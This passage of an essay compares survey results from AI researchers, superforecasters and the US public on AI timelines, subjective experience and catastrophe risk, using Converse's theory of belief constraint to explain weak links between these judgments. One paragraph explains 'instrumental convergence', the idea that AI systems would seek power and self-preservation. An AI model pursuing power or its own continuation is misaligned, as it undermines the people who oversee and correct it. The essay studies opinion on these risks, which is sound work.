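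*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) is a good model for comparing researchers with the public. In May 2024, the team asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI would exist that can feel and perceive from its own point of view. Both groups read the same definition. Within each group, some people gave probabilities for fixed years and others gave years for fixed probabilities. The team then fitted a curve to each person's answers to combine the two formats.

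Among people who named years, the median year for a 50% chance of AI having subjective experience was 2050 for both researchers and the public, and the combined forecasts didn't differ significantly. But the public gave a higher chance that AI would *never* have subjective experience, with a median of 25% compared with 10% for researchers. The format that asked for years didn't allow "never" as an answer, so this disagreement would have been easy to miss without a separate question.

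This result makes it more plausible that differences between the questions caused some of the 35-year gap in GovAI's 2018 comparison. It isn't proof, because AI researchers have no special expertise in consciousness and may have been guessing as much as everyone else. Dreksler and colleagues also found that 59% of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, compared with 46% of researchers. Here the public saw more danger without expecting an earlier date, though the question only compared the two kinds of AI and didn't mention extinction.

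The LEAP panel comes closer to the subject because it asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about both AI progress and serious harm. Its members of the public are mostly unusually engaged participants from earlier studies, weighted to resemble the country. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the questions on progress, which the panel answered in April and May. The panel answered the questions on harm in May and June.

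| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median chance by 2050 that AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage in one event | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Superforecasters expected the fastest progress and gave the highest chance of a major disaster, while the public expected the slowest progress and gave the lowest chance. We would expect this order if people link the two judgments, but three groups would line up this way by chance one time in six. A disaster that kills 50 people is also far less severe than extinction. In 2022, superforecasters had given a much lower extinction risk than the specialists, so a group can expect disasters and still think humanity will survive them.

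The public was also the least positive about AI's effects yet gave the lowest chance of a disaster, a combination that a general dislike of AI can't explain. The public may expect AI to matter less. The forecaster Nate Silver devised a ten-point scale of technological importance, on which credit cards score 7 and electricity 8. Members of the public who took part in both of the institute's surveys on average expected AI to reach 7.25 on this scale by 2040, while the experts expected 8.06.

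In its spring survey, the institute also asked about AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree it existed before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters said 80% and 2047. The institute's summary gives no AGI date for the public, and its summary of the later survey gives no public estimate for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The published comparison between the public and experts therefore doesn't cover both human-level AI and anything close to extinction.

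### Converse and loosely connected opinions

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse, gives a reason why the public might link the two judgments less than experts do. Converse argued that most people's opinions on different issues are only loosely connected. He used the term *constraint* for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. Among candidates for Congress in 1958, the average association between opinions on different domestic issues was 0.53, compared with 0.23 among ordinary Americans.

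Converse thought that some of the constraint between beliefs comes from logic but much of it is social. A small number of thinkers combine ideas into packages, and people who follow politics closely learn which opinions go together. Someone who rarely hears the debate may adopt one idea without the others.

The arithmetic link between AI's arrival and extinction follows from logic, so anyone might notice it. The view that AI is both near and deadly is more like one of Converse's packages of beliefs. People who have read the arguments can be expected to accept or reject both parts together, while others may believe only one. For instance, a person might think AI will outsmart everyone by 2030 because they heard it on the news, without having considered what it might do next.

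Christopher Achen, another American political scientist, argued in 1975 that vague survey questions add noise that weakens correlations, and that Converse had blamed voters for the questions' faults. With the example reliabilities used earlier, a true correlation of 0.25 among the public would appear as about 0.14, and a pollster might wrongly conclude that the public linked AI's arrival with extinction less strongly than experts did.

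Robert Lane had raised a different difficulty in *Political Ideology* (1962), based on long interviews with 15 working men. The men did connect their opinions, but through personal reasoning that didn't follow the standard ideologies. The Americans who told Rethink Priorities that AI was not a threat *yet* may be similar. They connected timing with danger in their own way, often by reasoning from what AI could do in 2023.

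Many AI experts haven't heard the arguments either. In Field's survey, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like power and self-preservation, and it is central to the case that advanced AI would be dangerous. Experts more familiar with it were less likely to believe that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought more about AI risk also seemed to give higher estimates of it. But worried people may read more about the subject, so exposure to the arguments isn't necessarily the cause.

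By Converse's theory, the important difference is whether people follow the debate about AI risk, and many researchers, like the public, don't. Even among the 59 people surveyed in February 2026, who follow the debate more closely than almost anyone, the correlation between the two judgments was only −0.25.

### Three predictions about the public

If the public links the two judgments as experts do, people who expect AI sooner should give somewhat higher extinction estimates, with many exceptions. Neither surveys of experts nor their arguments with each other suggest a stronger link. The LEAP figures fit this, but they compare groups rather than individuals. Rethink Priorities' chart of correlations from April 2023 is more direct evidence about individuals, though it covers whether they think AI will surpass people, not when.

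If the public links the two judgments less closely than researchers do, the correlation between them should be closer to zero among the public as a whole and stronger among those who have followed the debate. In YouGov's polls, Americans who said they knew a lot about AI were more concerned about extinction, but they may not connect that concern more closely with when human-level AI will arrive. Testing this would take large samples of both researchers and the public. A correlation from 59 experts is far too imprecise to compare with the public's, but one from the roughly 1,700 researchers who answered the 2023 question about tasks would have a margin of error of about ±0.05.

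The remaining possibility is that the public's views depend mainly on how much people like or distrust AI. If so, extinction estimates should correlate most closely with fears of other harms and only weakly with arrival expectations. This prediction has the best support. In the AIMS supplement, people who thought extinction likely tended to expect other kinds of harm from AI (an average correlation of about 0.65). Swedes who expected AI to damage democracy and employment were also far more likely to expect a superintelligence beyond human control. Extinction estimates may still be weakly linked to arrival expectations, because both distrust of AI and expectations about its progress can affect a person's answer.

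Experts may be similar to the public in this respect. The camps that Field and Rosenberg and colleagues describe disagree mainly about whether AI would be controllable and how dangerous it would be, and much less about whether it will arrive. Whether experts see AI as a tool or an agent may influence their judgments in roughly the way that liking or distrusting AI influences the public's.

The institute could test all three predictions with its LEAP panel. It surveyed the same panel about AGI and catastrophe within two months, so it could calculate the correlation between the two sets of answers separately for experts, superforecasters and the public. It could also check whether members of the public who dislike AI give higher estimates of catastrophe regardless of when they expect AGI.
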